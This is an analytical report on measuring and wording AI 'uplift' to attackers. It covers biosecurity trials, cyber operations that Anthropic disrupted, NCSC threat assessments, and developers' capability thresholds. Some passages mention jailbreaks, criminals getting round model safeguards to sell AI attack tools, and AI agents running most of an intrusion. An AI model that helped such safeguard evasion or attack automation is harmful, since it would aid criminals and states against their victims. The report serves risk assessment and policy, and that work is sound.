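Anthropic also tested whether AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, using the harmless problem of protecting a crop from disease. In June, three specialists in plant disease and three generalist biologists each worked with an AI expert. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, so this is not evidence that they do better. In a September repeat with five pairs, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although graders couldn't reliably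 tell which plans came from specialists. The results suggest that AI narrows the gap, but with so few pairs, a substantial advantage for specialists could have gone undetected.

In the June exercise, the pairs used AI to finish in 16 hours what graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without it. Nobody did the task without AI to check that estimate.

All of these tests ended with written plans, and Anthropic was testing its own products. Larger trials with experts would be difficult. METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and that dangerous subjects need closer oversight. Experts also vary so much that two small groups may not be comparable. One solution is for each expert to do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Each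 person then serves as their own baseline, so a much smaller trial can detect the same effect.

### Novice uplift and expert uplift

Some biosecurity writers argue that evaluators focus too much on novices. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model first. If governments wait until novices succeed in a trial, AI may already have been helping more dangerous people for years. Past attacks also suggest that trained people are a serious threat. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had members with graduate degrees in science, and investigators concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

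The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. The United States has at least 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have doctorates in biology. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, that would be 300 people in the whole population but only 0.2, on average, among the biologists. Raising the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points for each of the 300 would add as many expected attacks as raising it by 15 percentage points for the biologists who wanted to cause mass death.

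That calculation assumes that the wish to cause mass death is equally common in both groups, that everyone with that wish makes one attempt, and that each success does equal harm. The historical cases cast doubt on the first assumption, and the third may be wrong because an expert might well cause more harm. The evidence also only partly supports the timing argument. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise, and that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors. But in the crop exercises, generalists with AI nearly matched specialists, which suggests that people with some training may gain more than people at the top of their field.

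The best reason to test experts is that their results could serve as an early warning. This doesn't imply that uplift for novices matters less. An evaluator who has tested only one group should not write about "users" or "attackers" in general.

### Capability tests and states

A capability test compares a model with human experts and doesn't involve an attacker. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 21.6% for experts. A state could presumably use such a model in place of some specialist advice, but it can also employ specialists, so the score doesn't show how much more the state could achieve with the model.

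High test scores have already proved a poor guide to uplift for novices. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the same test before the Active Site trial began. The trial's AI group had access to o3 but finished the core tasks no more often than the internet group.

The most relevant tests for states measure skills that even a government would struggle to hire. In one, models and people analyse experimental data and design new biological sequences. The company that runs the test has given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market since 2018. One of Mythos 5's attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. Anthropic treats success on this test as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous capability it worries about, because a design still has to work outside the computer.

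These scores also apply only if the actor can get full use of the model. SecureBio's figures leave out questions that the model refused to answer, so they don't measure what an ordinary customer would get. But Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It doesn't believe such states are currently making this a priority.

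### Observed operations

Evidence from real attackers avoids the problem of substitute tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic described operations by suspected state groups, criminals and political activists that it had disrupted since December 2025. It judges uplift in cyber operations by speed, scale and depth.

Gains in speed are the easiest to see. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage operation used AI to revise its tools automatically whenever security products detected them.

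A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. One criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The Russian operation targeted more than twenty organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies.

Depth is harder to define, but two cases seem to illustrate it. The Russian operators spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software. A Chinese-speaking espionage group used AI to search network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of its automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

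All of these figures describe what attackers did with AI. To measure uplift, we would also need to know what the same attackers would have done without it. Anthropic estimates that, a year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. This is plausible, and Anthropic's investigators are well placed to judge, but it is an opinion. Investigators could test it by comparing a group's victims per month before and after it adopted AI, although its targets and their defences would also have changed.

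Observed operations are also becoming harder to sort by type of attacker. Two members of the Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because AI gives small groups abilities that once required a state. If so, an evaluator who attributes an operation to a state because it looks advanced may credit states with uplift that went to someone else.

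Anthropic's biological cases are better evidence of interest than of uplift. Anthropic found scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, using its models for research with both peaceful and dangerous applications, often after evading its regional restrictions. In one case, it judged that its weaker models had mainly given clerical help. In another, a user drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, or that the cases show an imminent threat.

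Anthropic selected these cases from the users it disrupted because they were notable and new, so we can't infer from them how common such operations are or what a typical criminal gains. The cases are also unlikely to include people who tried to use AI for an attack and got nothing useful from it, or those who escaped detection, which skilled states are probably best at doing.

Developers also see only part of what an attacker uses. Several of the actors used more than one company's models, and one platform for biologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. When a user has such a substitute, the uplift from AI as a whole could be large even if the uplift from Claude is small. Developers may also be unable to see an operation's final effects. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens after an influence campaign's material goes live, and some claims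 about cyber attacks come from the attackers themselves.

Heavy use of AI does not imply great harm. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique. An evaluator can use these cases to show that a particular kind of help is possible and that real attackers want it. The cases don't provide the comparison needed to claim that AI has made states or criminals a certain number of times more effective.

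### The evidence by actor

| Actor | Best evidence | Comparison used | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, laboratory biology | Trial of 153 people by Hong and colleagues | AI and internet against internet alone | Core tasks: 5.2% against 6.6%. Typical task: ratio of 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Mid-2025 models and very few successes |
| Novices, on-screen biology | Cohorts of 10 and 47 studied by Zhang and colleagues | AI and internet against internet alone | Accuracy of over 17% against about 5% | No physical work |
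| Trained scientists, biology | Trial with groups of 12, 10 and 6 by Anthropic | Two AI models against internet alone | Fewer critical errors, but no complete plan | Tiny groups and written plans only |
| Criminals and activists, cyber | Operations disrupted by Anthropic | Investigators' estimate of the staff once needed | Break-ins within hours and dozens of targets per operator | Notable cases only, with no measured baseline |
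| States | Capability tests, and operations disrupted by Anthropic | Models against human experts; no measured baseline for operations | Scores above experts, and AI in every phase of one espionage campaign | Unknown what the same state would achieve without AI |

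## How have governments worded AI uplift for different attackers?

Nobody has measured how much AI helps criminals or hostile states, so governments rely on expert judgment to plan against them. One unusually detailed example, the January 2024 assessment by Britain's NCSC, rated the uplift AI would give three types of actor at five stages of an attack over the following two years.

### The January 2024 ratings

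| Attack stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
| Making tools (hostile software) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |
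| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Carrying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

A key under the original table ranks four sizes from smallest to largest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. Few readers would guess that "moderate uplift" is less than "uplift". For researching targets, for example, the table gives novices "uplift" and states "moderate uplift", so someone who missed the key could easily conclude that states gain more, when novices do.

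Plain "uplift" is the most common rating, with six of the fifteen cells. In the accompanying text, the same word also means any gain. The NCSC writes that AI "provides capability uplift in reconnaissance and social engineering", although the table gives two of the three actor types only "moderate uplift" in reconnaissance. The NCSC also writes that less powerful states, and most companies that sell to states, will gain "moderate" uplift in deception, reconnaissance and carrying data out. Two of those three ratings are a step higher in the table. The text covers eighteen months and the table two years, which might explain the difference, but the NCSC doesn't say so.

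The key ranks the levels of uplift but doesn't quantify them, so a reader can't tell whether the step from "moderate uplift" to "uplift" means a few more successful attacks or ten times as many.

The rating for states' tools has a different problem, because it gives a likelihood where the other fourteen cells give a size. On the PHIA yardstick, a "realistic possibility" is about 40% to just under 50%, but it is unclear whether this is the chance of any uplift or of the third rank on the scale. The text suggests that the doubt was about whether highly capable states had collected enough malware to train an AI model that could make malware harder to detect, which the NCSC considered a realistic possibility. A state with such a collection might gain a great deal, and a state without one very little. If this was the reasoning, the cell could have given a size for each case.

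The other fourteen cells give a size without a likelihood. The text supplies a few of the missing likelihoods. For example, it says that up to 2025, less-skilled actors "will almost certainly benefit from significant capability uplifts" in targeted deceptive messages. This is one of the clearest judgments in the assessment because it gives the actor, stage, size, likelihood and period, though it lacks a baseline and a confidence rating.

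The missing baseline matters because the NCSC also says that every type of attacker was already using AI. The table's uplift "over next two years" could mean the gain over what attackers could do in January 2024 with the AI they already had, or the gain over having no AI at all. A fraudster who had been using a chatbot since 2023 might gain little by the first measure and a lot by the second.

### Novices and their tools

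The table and the text are inconsistent about who gains from using AI to make tools. In the table, novices get "moderate uplift (from low base)" and the middle group, which includes organised criminals, gets only "minimal uplift". But according to the text, any limited uplift in this area will "highly likely be restricted to existing threat actors" who are already capable.

The difference between relative and absolute uplift could explain this. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a novice's chance of making a working tool from 0.1% to 0.3%, and an organised gang's chance from 30% to 33%. AI triples the novice's chance but multiplies the gang's by only 1.1, so a table of relative uplift would rank the novice higher. The absolute uplift is 0.2 percentage points for the novice and 3 percentage points for the gang, so an author using absolute uplift could say that capable groups get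 nearly all the benefit.

The arithmetic works, but the NCSC would have had to switch measures between the table and the text without saying so, and to use "restricted to" to mean "mostly enjoyed by". A relative reading also fits other parts of the table badly. All three actor types get "uplift" in carrying data out, but a state that already succeeds 80% of the time can't improve its success rate by more than a quarter, while a novice's could increase several times over. The ratings might instead measure speed or effort, which have no such ceiling. The phrase "from low base" describes where novices start, so it is compatible with either measure.

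A better explanation is that novices will get their tools from other people. The NCSC expected the middle group to pass AI-enabled tools to novices, and thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell them to anyone willing to pay. The text about restricted uplift may therefore cover only people who use AI to make tools, while the table also includes people who buy them. A smaller conflict about timing remains, because the text seems to place much of the selling towards 2025 and beyond.

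The two explanations have different implications for defenders. If novices' chance of making their own tools was tiny and has only tripled, they remain a minor threat. If they can buy good tools, police would do well to target the sellers.

### What changed in May 2025

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, refers to "highly capable state actors", "skilled cyber actors", "skilled cyber criminals" and several other groups without defining them. It has no table setting the groups side by side and no scale for the size of uplift, so readers who want to know how uplift for organised crime had changed since 2024 have no rating to compare.

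In the assessment, the NCSC says skilled criminals will highly likely try to get round the safeguards on AI models so they can sell AI tools as a service, and that this "will uplift (from a low base)" novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists. This supports the idea that novices gain by buying tools. But the NCSC no longer says how much they gain, and it doesn't attach a likelihood term to the gain itself.

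The largest change is in the stage of an attack where AI helps most. In 2024 the NCSC said AI would primarily help attackers deceive people. In 2025 it said the most significant development would highly likely come from finding and exploiting flaws in software. It also judged that AI would highly likely improve the discovery of previously unknown flaws by skilled actors who could adapt or build their own models. Fifteen months earlier, it had seen only a realistic possibility that AI would help the most capable states with their tools. The probability seems to have risen from just under even to 80–90%, although the two judgments cover different actors and somewhat different tasks. The NCSC describes the newer assessment as building on the older one but doesn't explain why its judgment changed, which American analysts would have had to do for a change this large.

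The NCSC also dropped its 2024 assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. Its 2025 assessment instead warns that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a 55–75% chance of something the NCSC did not foresee. This warning works as an informal statement of low confidence, since a surprise could overturn many of the other judgments. But it applies equally to all of them, so a reader can't tell that a claim about hackers' existing habits is probably more reliable than one about software that nobody has built yet.

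Secrecy could explain some of this vaguer wording, but not why the NCSC left out a baseline or a definition of "skilled". The NCSC draws on classified intelligence, and Tech Monitor quotes Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 assessment, as saying that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". An agency may be unable to explain why it thinks a particular state is ahead without revealing how it knows. It might also have to withhold a rating if the rating could show the state what the agency had missed. However, the NCSC also used classified sources in 2024, when it published fifteen ratings.

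Another defence is that most readers don't need the detail. The NCSC wrote both assessments for an audience that ranges from government bodies to sole traders, and a sole trader who wants to avoid fraud doesn't need a table of state capabilities. Dropping a confusing scale may even have been an improvement. But both assessments are also for cyber-security professionals, who have to choose which attackers to prepare for. A table at the back would give them the detail without distracting other readers.

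### "Unlikely to 2027"

The most testable judgment in the 2025 assessment is that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027", which means a chance of about 25–35% on the yardstick.

AI has since taken over much of the work in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated. In most of the cyber operations it described that month, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One criminal group, with AI agents doing nearly all the work, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

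Whether any of this contradicts the NCSC depends on how you read its wording. If choosing the target counts as part of the attack, none of these operations was fully automated. If automation need only start after a person has chosen the target, a few may come close, though AI doing "nearly all the work" still falls short of full automation. "End-to-end" implies that AI must complete every stage, from research to stealing the data.

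"Advanced" is harder to define. None of Anthropic's cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique, so none would count as advanced if the definition required one. Several would count if the word meant work that recently needed a large, skilled team.

Even "development" is ambiguous, because someone could develop such an attack and never use it on a real victim. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking range (a simulated network for practising attacks) built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The range had no deliberately planted flaw. An assessor would have to consider this result if demonstrations count, but could ignore it if only attacks on real organisations do. The deadline is also unclear, since "to 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year.

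None of these events is a fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack on a strict reading, though several may be on a loose one. The lack of a clear case is weak evidence that none has happened, because victims usually can't tell whether a person was directing the software that attacked them. Anthropic could tell because it had records of how the attackers used its models. Such records may not exist when attackers run an open model on their own machines.

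Suppose an attack that met everyone's definition occurred before the deadline. The NCSC's estimate could still have been right, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. The attack would favour an assessor who had said 80% over one who had said 30%, but only by a ratio of 8 to 3. If no such attack occurred, the result would favour the 30% assessor by 7 to 2. Someone who already had good reason to trust one assessor more might reasonably still do so after either result.

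Many such judgments would be more informative than one. If the NCSC had called twenty unrelated events "unlikely" and twelve of them had happened, bad luck probably wouldn't explain it. If each event had a 30% chance, twelve or more would happen in only about one in 200 such sets.

In the next sentence of the assessment, the NCSC says that skilled cyber actors "will need to remain in the loop". This claim is much easier to refute, because a single fully automated advanced attack would prove it false. It also has no likelihood term, although the NCSC says it uses the yardstick for every judgment. Together, the two sentences leave readers unsure whether the NCSC thought such an attack had a 30% chance or no chance.

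Some of the other judgments have held up well. In both assessments, the NCSC expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. In November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, still attributed the growing danger to old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit at scale.

The 2024 judgment about sophisticated uses of AI is harder to assess. The NCSC judged that these were highly likely to be limited to attackers with good training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking. Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and its cases involved general-purpose commercial models. But nearly all of that evidence comes from after January 2026, when the two years covered by the NCSC's judgment ended. The NCSC also saw "a realistic possibility that these factors may become less important over time". It was giving almost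 even odds that something "may" happen, without giving a date, so no outcome could count against it.

### From assessment to headline

The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the agency's judgment that a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware is "highly likely" (about 80–90%) to hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

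The NCSC headlined its own press release, *Cyber chief*, "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". This turns a probability into a fact and replaces one kind of attack with a much broader category, which is more likely to occur. The headline of the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), turned the forecast into advice, but the story kept "highly likely". AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) presented the attacks as certain in its headline but opened with "will likely face", which is weaker than the NCSC's wording.

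A news report can also attach a likelihood term to the wrong claim. According to The Straits Times, Horne planned to say that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to attack British infrastructure with AI. He applied "highly likely" to China's intent and stated its position as a fact. The newspaper's opening sentence instead called China "likely the best equipped", which turned the claim he had stated as fact into a probability. Horne's own sentence is easy to misread because it begins with "we know" and then says "highly likely".

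The same thing happened in 2025, with errors in both directions. The assessment said there was "a risk" that AI developers would put quick releases ahead of security, but in its press release the NCSC said they "will almost certainly" put speed first. Tech Monitor reported that AI tools "will likely" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, where the assessment had said "almost certainly".

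Agencies can't control what journalists write, and a headline has little room for caveats. But the NCSC could have written "AI-powered ransomware attack on UK infrastructure highly likely by 2028", which is about as long as the headline it used.

### Use, speed and capability

An attacker can use AI without getting any uplift from it. The ransomware judgment could come true if a gang used AI to write malware that it could easily have written without AI. According to the annual review, it is also highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use" AI in cyber operations by 2028. That would be true even if the AI saved them only a few hours. Neither judgment includes an estimate of how many more attacks will succeed.

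The review comes closer to judging uplift when it says it is "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier. That is a relative measure, but the multiplier could be 1.1 or 10. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, says AI is highly likely to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" with which hostile actors operate. Defenders can tell from this what kind of change to expect, but not how large it will be.

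Adding a scale to a claim can change its likelihood. In May 2025 the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency later judged that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit such flaws in old technology "at scale" by 2028. The later judgment requires attackers to use AI widely, whereas even a slight improvement in their abilities would satisfy the earlier one. The weaker likelihood term therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agency had become less worried.

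Three weeks after the annual review, the NCSC published a blog post on agentic frameworks, software that lets AI models carry out attacks with little supervision. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency said the tools these AI agents use provided "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already had, but that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible if the first refers to the kinds of things an attacker can do and the second to how much an attacker can get done. The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. Someone who could already break into one company in a week might now break into several.

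This comparison with attackers who don't have the frameworks provides a baseline, which most official statements lack. But it doesn't distinguish between types of attacker, and the same tool may help them in different ways. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these frameworks. A novice might rely on it for the entire attack, while a state might use it to save its specialists' time.

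The post also reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This seems to conflict with *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), which reported on 3 November that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both could be true if attackers used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, which would increase AI-assisted attacks without necessarily raising the total. In 2024 the NCSC said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But a higher total alone could also reflect better detection or a new conflict between states.

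Judgments of uplift can also be unclear about whether they account for how AI helps defenders. The 2024 assessment expected AI-based defences to offset some of the effect on the threat, but didn't estimate how much. The 2026 review says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", while David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term. Both can be right if defenders catch up later. But an attacker's capability could rise a great deal while the number of successful attacks stays the same, so an official reading about "uplift" needs to know whether it means greater capability or more successful attacks.

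### Allied governments and other official reports

Statements for a wider audience tend to say less about who the attackers are. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, says that "malicious actors" can use newly found flaws to attack systems at "a greater speed and scale than before". It doesn't distinguish novices from states or give a likelihood. "Can" is also ambiguous between ability and likelihood, as Kent noticed with "could".

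New Zealand's guidance is easier to defend on the basis of its audience than the British assessments are. It is meant to prompt senior leaders to ask their security teams questions such as how quickly they fix flaws, and the answers matter whoever the attacker is. An organisation that had to choose between protecting itself from petty criminals and from foreign spies would need more specific guidance.

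In June 2026 the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It opens with the claim that AI is "rapidly transforming cyber risk". Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) summarises the statement as a warning that, in the coming months, advanced models are "likely to increase cyber risk" for companies and governments. Five governments may find it hard to agree on a more detailed judgment. It is also unclear whether "likely" follows the British or the American scale, and greater "risk" could mean more attacks, more successful attacks or more damage from each.

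AI institutes usually report what models can do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes capability rather than uplift when it says AI agents are making "rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios". The NCSC's response to the solved hacking range, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, also describes capability, calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC had used "significant" in 2024 as the highest rank on its scale of uplift for attackers, but in 2026 it used the word for a model's abilities in a test.

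The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has to represent experts who disagree. ASIS International notes that, on the separate question of whether people could lose control of AI systems, the report describes a wide range of views, from experts who find this implausible to those who think it likely enough to worry about. A similar description could work for uplift if it gave the number of experts who held each view and explained what they disagreed about. Otherwise, an official can choose the experts whose opinion is most convenient.

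The table below compares one statement from each source against the seven items, so a gap means only that the statement lacks that item.

| Statement | Actor | Outcome or stage | Baseline | Size | Likelihood | Time horizon | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024, on novices | Less-skilled actors | Targeted deceptive messages | None | "Significant", the top rank | Almost certain | To 2025 | None |
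| NCSC, May 2025, on novices | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists | Opportunistic information gathering and disruption | "A low base", with no level | None | "Will", with no term | To 2027 | None |
| New Zealand's NCSC, April 2026 | "Malicious actors" | Exploiting newly found flaws | "Before", with no date | "Greater" speed and scale | "Can" | None | None |
| Five Eyes statement, June 2026, as summarised by Mishcon de Reya | None | Cyber risk to businesses and governments | None | None | Likely | Coming months | None |
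| NCSC annual review, November 2026, as reported by Constantin | China, Russia and other states | Routine use of AI for geopolitical goals | None | None | Highly likely | By 2028 | None |
| NCSC blog post, November 2026, as reported by Martin | Attackers using agentic frameworks | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Human attackers without the frameworks | Faster, cheaper and more thorough, with no figures | Already observed | Since September 2026 | None |
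| AISI, on AI agents | None | Realistic attack scenarios | None | "Rapid progress" in capability | Already observed | Present | None |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on developers' safeguards | Novices | Developing weapons | None | None | Developers could not rule it out | None | Low, by implication |

The January 2024 judgment is the oldest in the table and the only one with both a size rating and a likelihood term, though the scale behind it has faults. The NCSC's 2025 judgment about the same group of attackers has neither. None of the eight statements gives an explicit confidence rating. British analysts already have a standard way to produce one, and publishing "low", "moderate" or "high" would reveal much less about a secret source than publishing the reasons for the rating.

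## How do AI developers word their judgments?

AI developers have to act on their own uplift judgments, because they have promised stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of capability. They have to decide whether each new model has reached one of those levels, whereas a government agency can warn of "significant" uplift without saying how much is significant.

### Actors and baselines in the thresholds

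The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist.

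Anthropic defines the CB-2 actor unusually clearly. The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities, and the specialist is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic also states a baseline for CB-2, a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, but it states none for CB-1. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compared Anthropic's models with the internet as the "most easily accessible alternative", but the internet now offers plenty of AI models.

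OpenAI also separates novices from experts. According to the essay *AI and biological risk*, a model at OpenAI's "High" level can substantially help novices create or obtain dangerous weapons, and one at the "Critical" level can substantially help experts develop novel threats. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, help to novices had to be "meaningful" compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that only matched the best tools of 2023 could therefore show uplift against OpenAI's baseline but none against Anthropic's.

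Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sorted actors by resources instead of training. Its threshold covered actors with low to medium resources and required enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. OpenAI would class a scientist with a doctorate but no laboratory as an expert, while Google DeepMind could class the same person as a low-resourced actor, so "below the threshold" might mean different things for that scientist at the two companies.

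### A threshold that moved

Anthropic has changed both who its higher threshold covers and how much help counts. In March 2025, the threshold covered substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs". By February 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced this with the current wording to "better track the threat model of concern".

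The change soon affected a judgment. In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Uplift of that kind might well have met the February threshold. Readers who saw only that successive models had stayed below the threshold would not know that the threshold had changed.

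The new threshold is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons as damaging as COVID-19 and not only far worse ones. It is also easier to test, since evaluators can ask whether a team still needs the specialist. But a model could save a team years of work without replacing anybody. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that route. He also expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

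### "Significantly", "meaningfully" and "concerning"

Anthropic's policy doesn't define how much help is significant. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) explained "significant uplift" as capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else". This test depends on whether the help is available elsewhere, not on how large it is. Help that saves a year of work would not qualify if a rival's model offered it too, even though a trivial trick available from only one model would.

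Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) comes closest to giving a number. In a trial where people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic set its threshold at 2.8 times the score of people who had only the internet. The threshold measures the relative quality of the plans, so a plan with 2.8 times the score is not necessarily 2.8 times as likely to work. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

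In its chapter on sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic gives a proportional rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase". It gives no such example for how much a model helps a novice.

The wording can also change between a policy and a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. In a September system card, Anthropic explained CB-1 as meaning that Mythos 5.1 "could meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background "synthesize a known weapon". The policy says "significantly" instead of "meaningfully" and also includes deploying the weapon. Since an attack can fail at deployment, the system card describes a weaker capability than the policy does.

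OpenAI says it has no "indicative threshold" yet for "concerning uplift" on one of its newer tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Saying so is more useful than describing the result with an undefined adjective, because readers won't mistake the score for a judgment about whether the uplift is concerning.

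### The February 2026 ratings

Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Neither the summary nor the chapters on weapons define these ratings in numbers, so readers can tell that "very low" is less than "low" but not whether the difference is twofold or a hundredfold.

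It is also unclear whether the ratings describe likelihood or expected damage. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. It cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A 1% yearly chance of a comparable event would have an expected cost of $160 billion a year. Someone might call that risk very low based on its likelihood, but not based on its expected damage.

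Of the two qualifications after "but", "not negligible" sets a minimum level of risk and "substantial uncertainty" expresses low confidence. In the same report, Anthropic also described "significant uncertainty" about the risk from its more advanced models, and "high uncertainty" about whether they had crossed the lower threshold. It attached no such warning to its rating for known weapons, so a reader might infer more confidence about them than the report supports.

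Neither phrase is a rating of uplift. The rating for known weapons depends heavily on safeguards, since Anthropic thought its stronger models might already be able to help novices significantly. The rating for novel weapons is based on the models' limited abilities. "Very low" is therefore the rating for the weapons with which the models might help most, and anyone who reads the ratings as uplift will rank the two kinds of weapon in the wrong order.

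In the chapter on novel weapons, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not give well-resourced actors "substantial and catastrophically consequential uplift". In the summary, it left out the qualifiers and said the model was not yet capable of providing them any "uplift". The experts who tested the model had found it a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, which is consistent with the chapter's wording but not the summary's.

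The supporting argument also uses undefined words. Anthropic considered several ways an attacker might get round its safeguards and called four of them "unlikely". If each had a 1% chance of working, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be about 4%. At 25% each, which is still "unlikely" on the PHIA yardstick, it would be about 68%. Anthropic presumably meant something much nearer 4%, but readers have to assume this.

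Jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic had earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In February it reported knowing of none in more than six months, and called them "rare". The forecast is more specific than "rare", so it is much easier to check against later experience.

### Marginal and absolute risk

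Anthropic applies each rating to both "marginal" and "absolute" risk, terms that are easy to confuse with relative and absolute uplift. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

In an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.10% without AI, 0.30% with only the models of Anthropic's rivals, and 0.32% with Anthropic's models as well. If every developer were like Anthropic, the chance would be 0.15%.

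| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "marginal" risk | 0.32 − 0.30 | 0.02 points |
| Anthropic's "absolute" risk | 0.15 − 0.10 | 0.05 points |
| What the real industry adds | 0.32 − 0.10 | 0.22 points |

All three results are differences in percentage points, so none is a relative uplift. None is an absolute uplift either, because absolute uplift is the change in one actor's chance of success, and these results are changes in the probability of an attack somewhere in the world.

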